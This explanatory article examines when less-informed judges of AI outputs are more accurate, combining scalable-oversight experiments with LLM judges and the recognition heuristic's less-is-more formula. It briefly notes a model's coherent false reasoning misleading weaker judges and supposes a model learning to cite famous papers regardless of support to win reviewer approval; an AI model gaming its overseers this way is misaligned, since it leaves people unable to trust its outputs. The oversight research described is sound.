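# When an overseer with less information judges AI outputs more accurately

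## What it means for an overseer to have less information

An overseer is the person, institution or system responsible for checking an AI's outputs, and a judge is the human or AI that gives the verdict on a particular output. A judge with more information usually gives better verdicts, but sometimes less information or less knowledge goes with higher accuracy. Psychologists call this a less-is-more effect, and researchers who study AI judges have found cases that closely resemble it.

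*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) reports an experiment in which language models judged whether answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, were correct. The judges saw only the answer in one condition, and in the other they also saw the reasoning Qwen3-8B had written before answering. One question asked who the girl is in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns". Qwen3-8B answered Amanda Kessel, but the correct answer is Lisa Stelly. Its reasoning put the song on the wrong album, then described Kessel as a fan who had taken part in the shoot. This account was coherent but false, and the weaker judges accepted the answer once they had read the reasoning.

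Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe a contrasting case, in which extra information helped the judge. A user asked an AI assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not settle the question. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs, which is understandable, since a careful assistant should decline to guess when the facts are missing. When the same judge was also given the passages, it flagged the reply, because one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The judge in the earlier case was also given more to read, but that material was the model's own argument for its answer, not the documents the answer had to be consistent with.

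### Why the judge so often knows less

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. Bowman and colleagues (2022), quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), define it in terms of supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the field as a search for techniques that may let less capable systems oversee more capable ones. Such techniques matter because developers train AI systems partly on human feedback. As Kenton, Siegel and colleagues point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), they can continue to do so only if the feedback stays accurate when the systems reach and pass expert level. The breadth of a system's work also makes oversight difficult, and *Towards Scalable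 Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) starts from the situation in which no single human expert can verify that work from end to end.

Even when people are able to judge AI outputs, there are often too many to check. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it took 200 person-hours to label the feedback that five language models wrote on 366 faulty student programs. So developers use other language models for much of the judging, some of them weaker than the model under review.

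Some verdicts become training signals, and then the judge's mistakes can spread. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small language models on the verdicts of AI judges, with a reward of 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know". One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. On new questions, the model trained on that judge's verdicts refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known before. When the words "I don't know" were blocked, it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly.

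Other verdicts help determine whether a model is released at all. Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Updating our preparedness framework*, an internal group reviews reports on a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, then recommends to the company's leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. In September 2026, the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. After release, the overseer is often just a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes.

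*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using protocols in production to help weak judges, so most of what we know about these protocols comes from experiments.

### Four ways to have less

"Less information" is a loose phrase, and it covers at least four situations.

A judge may see less than the AI systems it judges. In some of Kenton and colleagues' tasks, two AI systems argue about an article that the judge cannot read. Giving the judge the article would, in principle, close this information gap.

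One judge can know less than another even when both read the same page, because the other remembers a relevant fact. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) modelled two forms of such ignorance using German cities. A person may never have heard of a city, or may have heard of it but not know much about it, such as whether it has a football team in the top league.

A judge can also have a capability gap, which means it can do less than the debaters with the same material. When Kenton and colleagues moved on to mathematics and logic problems, the judge saw the same question as the debaters but was less able to work out the answer. The researchers expect much of the long-run difference between people and superhuman AI to be of this kind, which can't be closed by sharing a document.

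Finally, a judge may have seen fewer past cases. Someone has to learn from experience which features go with good answers and how much weight each deserves. Jain and colleagues pooled the votes of 14 AI judges and got the best results by throwing out any output that at least four judges called invalid. They could find this threshold only because they already had human-labeled outputs.

An overseer can know a lot about a subject but see little of the relevant material, like an eminent chemist who reads only the last line of an answer. Kumar and colleagues found that the most capable judge they tested was worse at spotting errors without the source documents than a mid-range judge was with them.

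### Two different claims

The Green Day case suggests that the same judge can do better when it sees less. We call this the same-judge claim. To test it, we keep the judge fixed and change the input. Tu and colleagues write the two verdicts as J(q, a) and J(q, a, r), where J is the same model in both, q is the question, a is the answer and r is the reasoning.

The weaker-judge claim is that a weaker judge can do better than a stronger one on the same input. The comparison is between J_weak(q, a) and J_strong(q, a).

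The claim that the same judge is more accurate with less information is easy to confuse with the claim that a weaker judge is more accurate than a stronger one. If fluent reasoning fools a weak judge, that is a reason to withhold the reasoning from it, not a reason to prefer weak judges. If stronger judges handle the same reasoning better, that is a reason to prefer them. The same-judge claim concerns what to show a reviewer, while the weaker-judge claim concerns whom to appoint. An experiment that compares a weak model given only the answer with a strong model given the full transcript changes both the judge and the information, so its result supports neither claim.

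### Cues

More input can mislead a judge because judges usually can't observe correctness directly. They have to infer it from features they can observe, such as a citation or a confident tone. Any feature used this way is a cue.

Suppose a reviewer looks at 400 pairs of answers, with one correct answer in each pair. In 100 of the pairs exactly one answer cites a source, and in 80 of those 100 the answer with the citation is the correct one. The cue validity of citing a source is the share of correct inferences among the cases where the cue points one way:

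right / (right + wrong) = 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.80

The other 300 pairs don't enter into it. A reviewer who has nothing else to go on must guess there, and will get about 150 of them right, for a total of 230 out of 400, or 57.5%. So a cue can have high validity and still be of little use. Gigerenzer and Goldstein give real figures for the task of saying which of two large German cities has more inhabitants. Being the national capital has a validity of 1.00, but it separates only 2% of pairs. Having a team in the top football league has a validity of 0.87 and separates 30%. Used alone, with guessing elsewhere, the perfect cue yields about 51% correct answers and the imperfect one about 61%. (Merely having heard of a city can be a cue too. Its validity goes by the symbol α, while β stands for a person's accuracy when both cities are familiar and further knowledge has to decide.)

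Validity also depends on the set of cases. The figure of 0.87 holds for German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and might be quite different elsewhere. Similarly, fluent reasoning may be a decent sign of a correct answer among students who write fluently only when they understand the subject, but it could be nearly worthless among language models that write fluently either way. A judge that learned to trust fluency in people's writing would go on trusting it in the models' outputs.

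### Scoring a judge

A judge that accepts or rejects outputs can err by accepting a bad one (a false acceptance) or rejecting a good one (a false rejection). Its accuracy is the share of its verdicts that are correct.

Accuracy is misleading when most outputs are correct or most are wrong. Tu and colleagues used 500 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math questions, and Qwen3-8B answered 94% of them correctly. A judge that accepted every answer without reading it would be 94% accurate but catch none of the 30 errors. A judge that accepted 80% of the correct answers and rejected 80% of the wrong ones would be only 80% accurate, even though it would catch 24 of the errors.

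Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of good outputs accepted and the share of bad outputs rejected. The judge that accepts everything scores (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, which is chance, and the working judge scores 80%. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends this measure for choosing between judges and gives an example with 1,000 outputs, 83 of which violate a rule. The last row is added here for comparison.

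| Judge | Violations caught (of 83) | Clean outputs wrongly flagged (of 917) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63 | 133 | 85% | 81% |
| B | 47 | 69 | 90% | 75% |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 92% | 50% |

The judge that flags nothing has the highest accuracy. Collot and colleagues also show why this matters for comparing AI systems. Youden's J is a judge's rate of catching violations minus its rate of flagging clean outputs, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. When a judge measures the difference between two systems, the result is on average the true difference multiplied by J. If one system breaks the rule 10 percentage points more often than another, judge A will on average report a gap of about 6 points and judge B one of about 5.

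Real AI judges can score close to the bottom row. Most of the 14 that Jain and colleagues tested accepted more than 96% of valid feedback and rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with exactly those two rates would have a balanced accuracy of about 60% but an accuracy of 91%, slightly below the 92.5% it would get by accepting everything.

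These judges are lenient, meaning that they readily accept answers. Leniency is separate from skill at telling good answers from bad, and an experimenter can change it without changing what a judge knows. The judges in Yue and Vance's experiments return a probability that an answer is correct, and the experimenter picks the threshold for accepting it. At a threshold of 0.5, one judge accepted 70–80% of the answers from the untrained models. When Yue and Vance raised the threshold until it accepted 35%, the judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, even though it had given that answer a probability of 0.96.

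*Judging the Judges* (2024) uses a simple model to separate a judge's leniency from its skill. With probability P, the judge applies the criteria correctly. Otherwise it ignores them and labels the output "correct" with probability L, its leniency. The judge therefore accepts a good output with probability P + (1 − P)L and rejects a bad one with probability P + (1 − P)(1 − L). Balanced accuracy is the average of these two rates, (1 + P)/2, which doesn't depend on L.

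If P = 0.4 and L = 0.5, the judge is right 70% of the time on good and bad outputs alike. If extra material raises L to 0.9 and changes nothing else, the judge accepts 94% of good outputs and rejects 46% of bad ones. Its accuracy on the GSM8K answers then rises from 70% to 91%, so the extra material seems to help a lot. On Tu and colleagues' set of factual questions, where only 23% of the answers were right, accuracy falls from 70% to 57%, so the same material seems to hurt. Balanced accuracy is 70% throughout. Real judges won't follow the model exactly (a threshold at either extreme lowers balanced accuracy to 50%), but accuracy alone can't show whether a judge has become better or worse at telling good outputs from bad or just more inclined to accept them.

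Something similar happens with actual judges. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had a language model compare 200 answers about video clips with the correct answers, and varied only the four worked examples in its instructions. Human reviewers accepted 56.5% of the answers. The model accepted about 55% with two sets of examples that each had two "yes" and two "no" cases. With three "yes" examples and one "no", it accepted 86%, and made 66 false acceptances and 7 false rejections. That set also had a different mix of question types, which leaves some doubt about the cause. Balanced accuracy, calculated from the counts, was 59% with the uneven set, and 58% and 65% with the two even sets.

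## The recognition heuristic and the less-is-more formula

A judge that has to pick the better of two things can't be lenient, because it can't accept both. Accuracy is therefore a fair score, and guessing earns 50%. Psychologists discovered the less-is-more effect by accident while using a task of this kind, in which people say which of two cities has more inhabitants.

Ulrich Hoffrage needed one easy and one hard set of questions for his dissertation. He gave German students questions about German cities, which everyone expected to be easy, and about American cities, which everyone expected to be hard. The students did slightly better on the American cities, which ruined the experiment. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (2011) recall in *The recognition heuristic* that their research group puzzled over the result for days, until Anton Kühberger pointed out that having heard of a city is a clue to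 its size. The students couldn't use that clue for the German cities because they knew them too well.

### How ignorance can carry information

In *Models of Ecological Rationality*, Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002) turned the clue into a rule called the recognition heuristic. A person who recognizes only one of two objects infers that it has the higher value on the criterion, the quantity being compared. Recognition is all-or-nothing, so someone who has seen the name "Essen" once and knows nothing else about the city recognizes it just as much as someone who grew up there. The rule ignores anything else the person knows about the recognized object, and it gives no answer when the person recognizes both objects or neither.

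The recognition heuristic works only if people's ignorance follows a pattern. Newspapers write about big cities more often than small ones, and readers come to recognize the names they see, so never having heard of a city is some evidence that it is small. Goldstein and Gigerenzer measured these links for the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. They counted the *Chicago Tribune* articles about each city between 1985 and 1997 and asked 67 people in Chicago which names they had heard. The correlation was 0.70 between population and articles, 0.79 between articles and recognition, and 0.60 between population and recognition.

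Recognition therefore followed newspaper coverage more closely than population. *Inference from Ignorance* (Goldstein, 1998) lists the figures for the twelve largest cities. Essen was larger than Stuttgart, but the *Tribune* mentioned Essen in 93 articles and Stuttgart in 632. In the Chicago group, 28% recognized Essen and 63% recognized Stuttgart. The recognition heuristic would have led anyone who recognized only Stuttgart to pick the wrong city as the larger one.

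The validity of recognition as a cue, α, varies a lot by subject. Among 20 residents of Berlin, Goldstein and Gigerenzer found an average α of 0.95 for the ten largest Indian cities but only 0.64 for the ten largest seas. The relationship can also be reversed. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) used page views to measure popularity, which is a matter of degree and so is not quite the same as recognition. The more popular of two cities was the larger in 63% of their pairs. For chemical elements, it would be better to choose the less popular of the two, because the more popular one had the higher atomic number in only 24% of pairs. This is because famous elements, such as hydrogen, carbon and oxygen, tend to be light.

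### The formula

Suppose a person recognizes n cities out of N and takes a test on every possible pair. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, of three kinds:

| Cities recognized in the pair | Number of pairs | How the person chooses | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | n(N − n) | Takes the recognized city | α |
| Neither | (N − n)(N − n − 1)/2 | Guesses | 1/2 |
| Both | n(n − 1)/2 | Uses further knowledge | β |

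Multiplying each number of pairs by the chance of being right, and adding up, gives the expected number of right answers. Dividing that by the total number of pairs gives the expected accuracy:

f(n) = [n(N − n)α + (N − n)(N − n − 1)/4 + n(n − 1)β/2] / [N(N − 1)/2]

Goldstein and Gigerenzer illustrate it with three sisters in Paris who face a test on the 100 largest German cities. The youngest has never heard of Germany. The middle sister has picked up the names of 50 cities by listening in at her parents' cocktail parties. The eldest has been studying hard for her exams and recognizes all 100. For the sisters, α is 0.8 and β is 0.6. (The value of α is realistic, since the University of Chicago students whom the researchers surveyed had an α of about 0.8 for German cities. They chose β for illustration.)

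The test has 4,950 pairs. The middle sister recognizes exactly one city in 50 × 50 = 2,500 of them and gets 80% of those right, or 2,000. She recognizes neither city in 1,225 pairs and gets half of them right by guessing, or 612.5 on average. In the remaining 1,225 pairs she recognizes both cities and gets 60% right, or 735. Her total is 3,347.5, an accuracy of 67.6%. The eldest has to rely on further knowledge in every pair and scores 60%. The table adds some imaginary sisters in between.

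| Cities recognized | Pairs with one recognized | Pairs with neither | Pairs with both | Expected right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (youngest) | 0 | 4,950 | 0 | 2,475 | 50.0% |
| 20 | 1,600 | 3,160 | 190 | 2,974 | 60.1% |
| 50 (middle) | 2,500 | 1,225 | 1,225 | 3,347.5 | 67.6% |
| 60 | 2,400 | 780 | 1,770 | 3,372 | 68.1% |
| 99 | 99 | 0 | 4,851 | 2,989.8 | 60.4% |
| 100 (eldest) | 0 | 0 | 4,950 | 2,970 | 60.0% |

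Accuracy peaks at 60 recognized cities, and a girl who recognized only 20 would do as well as the eldest. They all read the same questions, so this is a case of the weaker-judge claim, where the weakness is a lack of knowledge rather than ability. Hiding information from the eldest wouldn't help her, since she would still recognize all the names.

### Why α greater than β is enough

The row for 99 cities contains the simplest proof, which Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2008) sketch in *The Recognition Heuristic and the Less-Is-More Effect*. Someone who recognizes every city scores β. If she had never heard of one of them, that city would appear in N − 1 pairs, a share 2/N of the test, and in those pairs she would score α instead. Her accuracy would be

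f(N − 1) = β + (2/N)(α − β)

which is higher than β whenever α is higher than β. So there is always at least one state of partial ignorance that beats full recognition.

With only one city missing, the advantage is tiny (0.4 percentage points for the sisters). To see where the rest comes from, consider what happens when someone who recognizes n cities learns the name of one more. In the n pairs that match the new city with a familiar one, she used to be right with probability α and is now right with probability β. In the N − n − 1 pairs that match it with an unfamiliar one, she used to guess and can now use recognition. Learning the name therefore raises her score as long as

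(N − n − 1)(α − 1/2) > n(α − β)

For the sisters, this means 0.3 × (99 − n) > 0.2 × n, which holds up to n = 59, so recognizing a 60th name still raises accuracy but recognizing a 61st lowers it. If β ≥ α ≥ 1/2, recognizing another name never lowers accuracy.

The effect also shrinks quickly as further knowledge improves. With β at 0.7 instead of 0.6, accuracy peaks at 72.6% when a person recognizes 75 cities, and full recognition gives 70%. The gap is 2.6 points, down from 8.1. These calculations hold α and β constant as n changes, although in reality both can shift with every name a person learns.

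### The original evidence

In their best-known example, Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. About two thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans correctly chose San Diego. Every German had heard of San Diego, but about half had never heard of San Antonio.

This is weak evidence. The sample was tiny, and the Germans who knew both names got the answer right even though they couldn't have used the heuristic. The correct answer has also changed. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Population Growth Holds Steady in Midsized Cities Amid Widespread Slowdown* (2026), San Antonio had 1,548,422 inhabitants in July 2025 and San Diego had 1,406,106, so a German who recognizes only San Diego would now be wrong if they used the heuristic.

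A computer simulation let α and β vary as they might for a real learner. The program learned the names of the 83 German cities in the order an American might, starting with those that the most Chicago students recognized (Munich, then Berlin). After each new name, it took a test on all possible pairs. In one condition the program could use only recognition, and its accuracy started at chance, rose, and fell back to chance once it recognized every city.

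In other conditions the program also learned facts about each city it recognized and applied take-the-best, which decides by the most valid cue that separates the two cities. With one cue, whether the city had ever hosted an exposition, accuracy still fell after the 58th city. With a second cue, whether the city had a team in the top football league, the program was less accurate when it had complete information than when it recognized only 23 cities. With nine cues the accuracy curve was almost flat, though 24 earlier points were still higher than the last.

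So the effect doesn't depend on holding α and β constant, and it can persist when the judge knows a fair amount. But the nine-cue result suggests that a judge who knows a lot may gain little from ignorance. Goldstein and Gigerenzer wrote the program to follow the heuristic, so its results don't show whether people follow it.

Twenty-two University of Chicago students chose between the two cities in every possible pair of the largest German cities. Six students were given the 25 largest cities (300 pairs) and sixteen were given the 30 largest (435 pairs). Each student also marked which cities they recognized, with half the students doing this before the test and half after. When students recognized only one city in a pair, they chose it 90% of the time on average, with individual rates from 73% to 100%. One student chose the recognized city in all 156 such pairs.

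A person can make the choices the heuristic predicts without using it. A student who has heard of Hamburg may also know that it has a large port, and choose it over an unfamiliar city for that reason. Goldstein and Gigerenzer therefore ran a further experiment, with 21 students, in which recognition conflicted with other information. The students were taught that 9 of the 30 largest German cities had a team in the top football league, and that cities with a team were larger than cities without one in 78% of pairs. They were also told the names of four well-known cities with a team and four without. This left five teams among the other 22 cities, so an unfamiliar city might have one. Anyone who gave no weight to recognition should have chosen the unfamiliar city over a familiar one without a team. The students chose the familiar city in 273 of 296 such pairs, or 92%.

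That is better evidence that people rely on recognition, but it doesn't show that relying on it made them accurate. The researchers had picked the pairs so that the unfamiliar city was the larger one in half of them, which meant that following recognition gave the right answer only half the time.

They also checked the formula against the answers of the sixteen students who had worked through the 30 largest cities. They rescored the test on the 29 largest cities, then the 28 largest, and so on down to two, and used the formula to predict whether average accuracy would rise or fall at each step. It predicted 26 of the 28 changes correctly, even with β set to 0.5 throughout. This is weaker support for the formula than it appears, because they recalculated α from the true populations at each step. For students who nearly always follow recognition, α is close to their actual accuracy on pairs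 where they recognize only one city, so the formula's inputs already included much of what it was meant to predict.

### A reviewer with two AI answers

Suppose a reviewer compares two AI answers to the same question, exactly one of which is correct. Each answer relies on a research paper that the model cites from memory, and the reviewer has no time to look the papers up. The criterion is correctness, and she recognizes an answer if she has heard of the paper it cites. If she has heard of only one paper, she picks the answer that cites it.

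Some evidence suggests this could work. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, gave three language models the titles and years of 9,108 papers and asked who wrote them. The error rate, which counts both invented and missing authors, was above 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for highly cited ones. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.75 between citation counts and the accuracy of AI-generated references. Frequent mention could therefore make the model more likely to get a paper's details right and the reviewer more likely to recognize the paper.

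The causal structure differs from that of the cities, though. A large population leads newspapers to mention a city, whereas here citations would be a common cause of the model's accuracy and the reviewer's recognition. If the model began to look papers up instead of relying on memory, recognition might become a weaker guide to accuracy, and the reviewer would have no way of noticing. A model that gets a paper's authors right may also still get its findings wrong.

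The result depends on what the reviewer recognizes. Suppose she goes by the names in the answers rather than the papers they cite. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) describes a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was Marie de' Medici. The model DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose the more popular Marguerite of Valois, as part of a general tendency to prefer well-known wrong options to less-known correct ones. A reviewer who had heard only of Marguerite would make the same mistake.

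The formula itself needs a small change. It assumes a test on every possible pair, but a reviewer sees only the pairs that come up. The shares of the three kinds of pair then have to come from counting them:

accuracy = (share with one recognized) × α + (share with neither) × 1/2 + (share with both) × β

Suppose the reviewer sees 200 pairs of answers. She has heard of exactly one of the two papers in 80 pairs, neither in 90 and both in 30. If α is 0.70 and β is 0.65, she can expect 56 + 45 + 19.5 = 120.5 right verdicts, or about 60%. A colleague with the same β who has heard of every paper can expect 65%. The first reviewer does worse even though α is higher than β, because she has to guess on 90 pairs. When α is higher than β, only some levels of partial recognition beat full recognition.

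The overseer's ignorance is an advantage only if several conditions hold, some of which come from the ones Gigerenzer and Goldstein set for the recognition heuristic in 2011.

1. She has heard of some of the cited papers but not all, and there are enough pairs in which she recognizes exactly one.
2. Among the answers she reviews, α is well above 0.5 and also above β.
3. She judges from memory. If each answer comes with a passage from its paper, she has something to go on even for a paper she has never heard of, and the heuristic was not meant for that situation.
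4. She knows the papers from her ordinary reading. A model that cites the same obscure paper in every answer will soon make it familiar. And if developers train the model on her verdicts, it may learn to cite famous papers whether or not they support the answer.
5. The pairs are a fair sample of a known class of cases. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein asked audiences outside the United States whether Detroit or Milwaukee was larger, some people chose Milwaukee without ever having heard of it, because they suspected a trick question. A reviewer whose pairs come from someone trying to fool her would have good reason for the same suspicion.
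6. She really does follow recognition when it applies.
7. Reviewers who recognize more papers have the same α and β as she does. This is a lot to ask, since someone who has heard of every paper in a field has probably read many of them. If the eldest sister's β had been 0.68 instead of 0.60, she would have beaten the middle one.

Recognition is harder to define when the judge is a language model, because most well-known names probably appear somewhere in its training data. Lehmann and colleagues tested ten models on questions such as which of two rivers is longer. On a set of pairs in which the more popular item was the larger one exactly half the time, the models were still roughly 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the more popular item was the larger one. The researchers also asked the models for the actual lengths, heights and populations. The models would have been right considerably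 more often if they had compared their own figures, so for them the additional knowledge was the better guide.

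## Tests of whether judges who recognize less are more accurate

In the formula, the middle sister beats the eldest because of three assumptions: that people choose the recognized object whenever they recognize only one, that α is higher than β, and that neither changes with the number of objects a person recognizes. Experimenters have often found α above β, but they disagree about how often people rely on recognition. Of the three assumptions, the constancy of α and β has the least experimental support.

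### Do people follow recognition?

In most experiments, people who recognize only one of two objects choose it 80–90% of the time or more. Pohl (2011), in *On the use of recognition in inferential decision making*, argues that this figure overstates how often they use the recognition heuristic. Other knowledge, such as knowing that Hamburg has a port, often favors the same choice, and some guesses also land on the recognized object. If someone chooses the recognized object in 70% of pairs and the other 30% of choices are guesses, another 30% or so were probably guesses that landed on the recognized object, which leaves only 40% that recognition could explain.

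People who relied on recognition alone couldn't tell when it was misleading them, so they would choose the recognized city equally often whether or not it was the larger one. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that participants in an experiment by Hilbig and Pohl chose the recognized city in 82% of pairs when it was larger and 76% when it was smaller. The difference is small, but it means some participants also used other knowledge.

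*Precise models deserve precise measures* (Hilbig, 2010) compares ways of measuring use of the heuristic. According to Pohl, a statistical model that separates reliance on recognition from guessing and other knowledge did best in Hilbig's simulations. Its estimates are lower than the raw rates but still above chance.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein answered in their 2011 review that averages hide differences between people. They reanalyzed an experiment in which Richter and Späth taught German participants which familiar American cities had an international airport. Participants chose a familiar city over an unfamiliar one 98% of the time if the familiar city had an airport and 82% if it didn't. Richter and Späth concluded that people weigh recognition against other evidence. But in the individual records, most participants still chose the familiar city without an airport 97–100% of the time, while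 the rest seemed to guess or follow some other rule. Gigerenzer and Goldstein also complained that their critics seldom specified a rival theory. They knew of only one study that did. It tested five models that combine recognition with other cues, and none predicted people's choices better than recognition alone.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein also deny ever claiming that people follow recognition on every question. Pohl had asked people to compare Swiss cities by population, where α was 0.86, and by distance from the center of Switzerland, where it was 0.51. People chose the city they recognized 89% of the time for population but only 54% for distance. Gigerenzer and Goldstein take this to mean that people first consider whether recognition is a sensible guide to the question. Pohl objects that someone who searches their memory for reasons to distrust recognition is no longer taking a shortcut.

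The argument grew heated enough that Marewski, Pohl and Vitouch (2011), in *Recognition-based judgments and decisions*, describe the special issue they edited on it as an adversarial collaboration. In 2014, Hilbig's *On the role of recognition in consumer choice* reported a consensus that the heuristic describes some people in some circumstances. Pohl's objection is serious for a theory of how people think, but it matters less for the formula, which requires only that people usually choose the recognized object.

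### Ten data sets

*Recognition-based inference* (Pachur, 2010) gathered ten data sets in which average α was higher than average β. The participants compared cities, islands, companies, music artists and athletes. If α and β had been constant, accuracy should have peaked among people who recognized some but not all of the objects. Only some of the data sets showed signs of this.

In one test, people judged which of two ice hockey players had scored more career points. Some participants had heard of more than 100 players and others of only 20, but those who recognized more players did no better, and a curve fitted to the results declined at the highest levels of recognition. In another test, laypeople predicted the matches of the 2004 European soccer championship. Although their α (0.71) was higher than their β (0.60), those who recognized more teams were more accurate.

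The effect would be hard to detect even if the formula were exactly right. With α at 0.8 and β at 0.7, the predicted advantage is 2.6 percentage points, and the formula predicts that people who recognize fewer than half of 100 objects do worse than people who recognize them all. Two people whose true accuracies differed by 2.6 points would each have to answer about 2,400 questions before the gap was twice its standard error. A study with a few dozen participants answering a hundred questions each could easily miss the effect or find it by chance.

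But Pachur also found that the validities changed with knowledge. In nine of the ten data sets, people who recognized more objects had a higher β, probably because they also knew more about the objects or used their knowledge better. α rose with the number of recognized objects in six sets and fell in four. It could fall for cities because many small cities are similar in size, and recognition is a poor guide to which of them is larger. It could rise in sports because the top ranks change quickly and fame lags behind.

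Pachur then simulated people learning the names of 100 objects, with α averaging 0.8 and β averaging 0.7, and varied how strongly each was correlated with the number of names learned. The correlation for β mattered far more. Even a correlation of 0.2 made less-is-more effects rarer, and no correlation for α could make up for it. For the hockey data, Pachur compared every pair of knowledge levels. With α and β constant, the less knowledgeable person was predicted to be more accurate in 2.4% of pairs. With the correlations people showed, the figure was 0.2%. So α can be higher than β across a group without ignorance giving anyone in it much of an advantage.

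### Lee's 225 students

Lee (2015), in *Evidence for and against a simple interpretation of the less-is-more effect*, tested whether people who recognize fewer cities are better at judging which of two is larger. Each of 225 students at the University of California, Irvine, saw up to 135 pairs of cities from Germany, the United States, Italy and the United Kingdom. The students said which city in each pair was larger and which cities they recognized.

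When students recognized only one city, they chose it about ten times as often as the other. Those choices were right 74% of the time, whereas choices between two recognized cities were right 64% of the time. The difference appeared in all four countries, ranging from about 5 percentage points for British cities to about 20 for German and Italian ones, and it held for 96% of the students.

The 74% isn't quite α, because it leaves out the pairs in which a student chose the unfamiliar city. If students chose that city only when they knew it was the right answer, 74% overstates how accurate recognition is. But the correction can't be large, because α would still be about 67% even if every one of those choices was right.

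When Lee plotted each student's overall accuracy against the share of cities they recognized, there was no peak in the middle, even though the result above looks like strong support for the less-is-more effect. The data supported a gently rising straight line about 15 times as strongly as an inverted U. A reviewer suggested an inverted U with its peak near 90% recognition, which is closer to what the theory predicts. The data supported the line about 100 times as strongly as that version.

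Both findings can be true because α varied with how many cities a student recognized. Among students who recognized very few cities in a country, recognition-based choices were right about 90% of the time, since the few names they knew belonged to the largest cities. Accuracy was also about 90% among students who recognized nearly every city, because the names they missed belonged to the smallest. In between, accuracy fell to 60–70%, because students who knew about half the names recognized some smaller cities and missed some larger ones.

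The table shows the formula's results for 100 cities using roughly these values and a β of 0.64, compared with those for a constant α of 0.74.

| Cities recognized | Accuracy if α is always 0.74 | α if it follows Lee's pattern | Accuracy with that α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54.5% | 0.90 | 57.4% |
| 50 | 65.6% | 0.65 | 61.0% |
| 70 | 67.0% | 0.65 | 63.2% |
| 90 | 65.7% | 0.90 | 68.6% |
| 100 | 64.0% | – | 64.0% |

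If recognition is equally accurate for everyone (a constant α), someone who recognizes half the cities judges more accurately than someone who recognizes them all. With Lee's pattern, that advantage disappears because recognition is least accurate for the people who can use it most often.

The last row is a problem for this explanation. If β stays at 0.64, accuracy must still drop between 90 and 100 cities, but Lee found no drop among the students who recognized nearly every city. A modest rise in β could hide the drop, and Lee's data only weakly favor a constant β. Most of the high recognition rates also came from American cities, so pooling the four countries partly compares different sets of questions, although Lee saw no decline within the American data either.

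Lee's students were right 74% of the time when they recognized only one of the two cities and 64% of the time when they recognized both, but the students who recognized more cities were still slightly more accurate overall. Suppose a company found the same two figures for reviewers choosing between pairs of AI answers that each cite a research paper, depending on whether the reviewers had heard of one paper or both. This wouldn't show that people who have read less would be more accurate reviewers. They would also have to guess more often, and they may be worse at the pairs where recognition applies.

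The same caution applies to an experiment Pachur cites, in which people tried to pick the richest person from a set of Britons. They did better on sets that included someone they didn't recognize. The experiment compares the same people's answers to different questions, so it can't show that people who recognize fewer Britons do better.

### Comparing judges on the same pairs

Another difficulty is that α and β describe different pairs, and the pairs in which both objects are familiar may be harder or easier than the others. To find out whether ignorance helps someone, we need to know how accurate they would be on the same pairs if they recognized everything.

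Smithson (2010), in *When less is more in the recognition heuristic*, makes this comparison for a person who recognizes six of ten objects. The person has one cue besides recognition, such as a rough ranking, but can apply it only to the objects they recognize.

| Objects recognized in the pair | Number of pairs | Right when six objects are recognized | Right when all ten are recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
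| One | 24 | 17 | 14 |
| Neither | 6 | 3 (by guessing) | 2 |
| Both | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 45 | 34 (76%) | 30 (67%) |

Here α is 17/24 (0.71) and β is 14/15 (0.93). The person does better with partial recognition even though α is lower than β, because the additional cue happens to work very well for the six familiar objects and poorly for the rest.

Smithson also gives an example of the reverse. With a different cue and a different set of familiar objects, α is 0.67 and β is 0.60, so the original condition is met. But the person does better when recognizing all ten objects, with 35 of the 45 pairs right, than when recognizing six, with 28 right. In the 24 pairs with only one familiar object, recognition gives 16 right answers, while the further cue would have given 20.

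A test should therefore compare recognition with further knowledge on pairs where the person recognizes only one object. If further knowledge would do at least as well as guessing on pairs where both objects are unfamiliar, a less-is-more effect can occur only if recognition does better than further knowledge on the pairs with one familiar object. This comparison is hard to make in an experiment because nobody can observe what a person would have done with knowledge they don't have.

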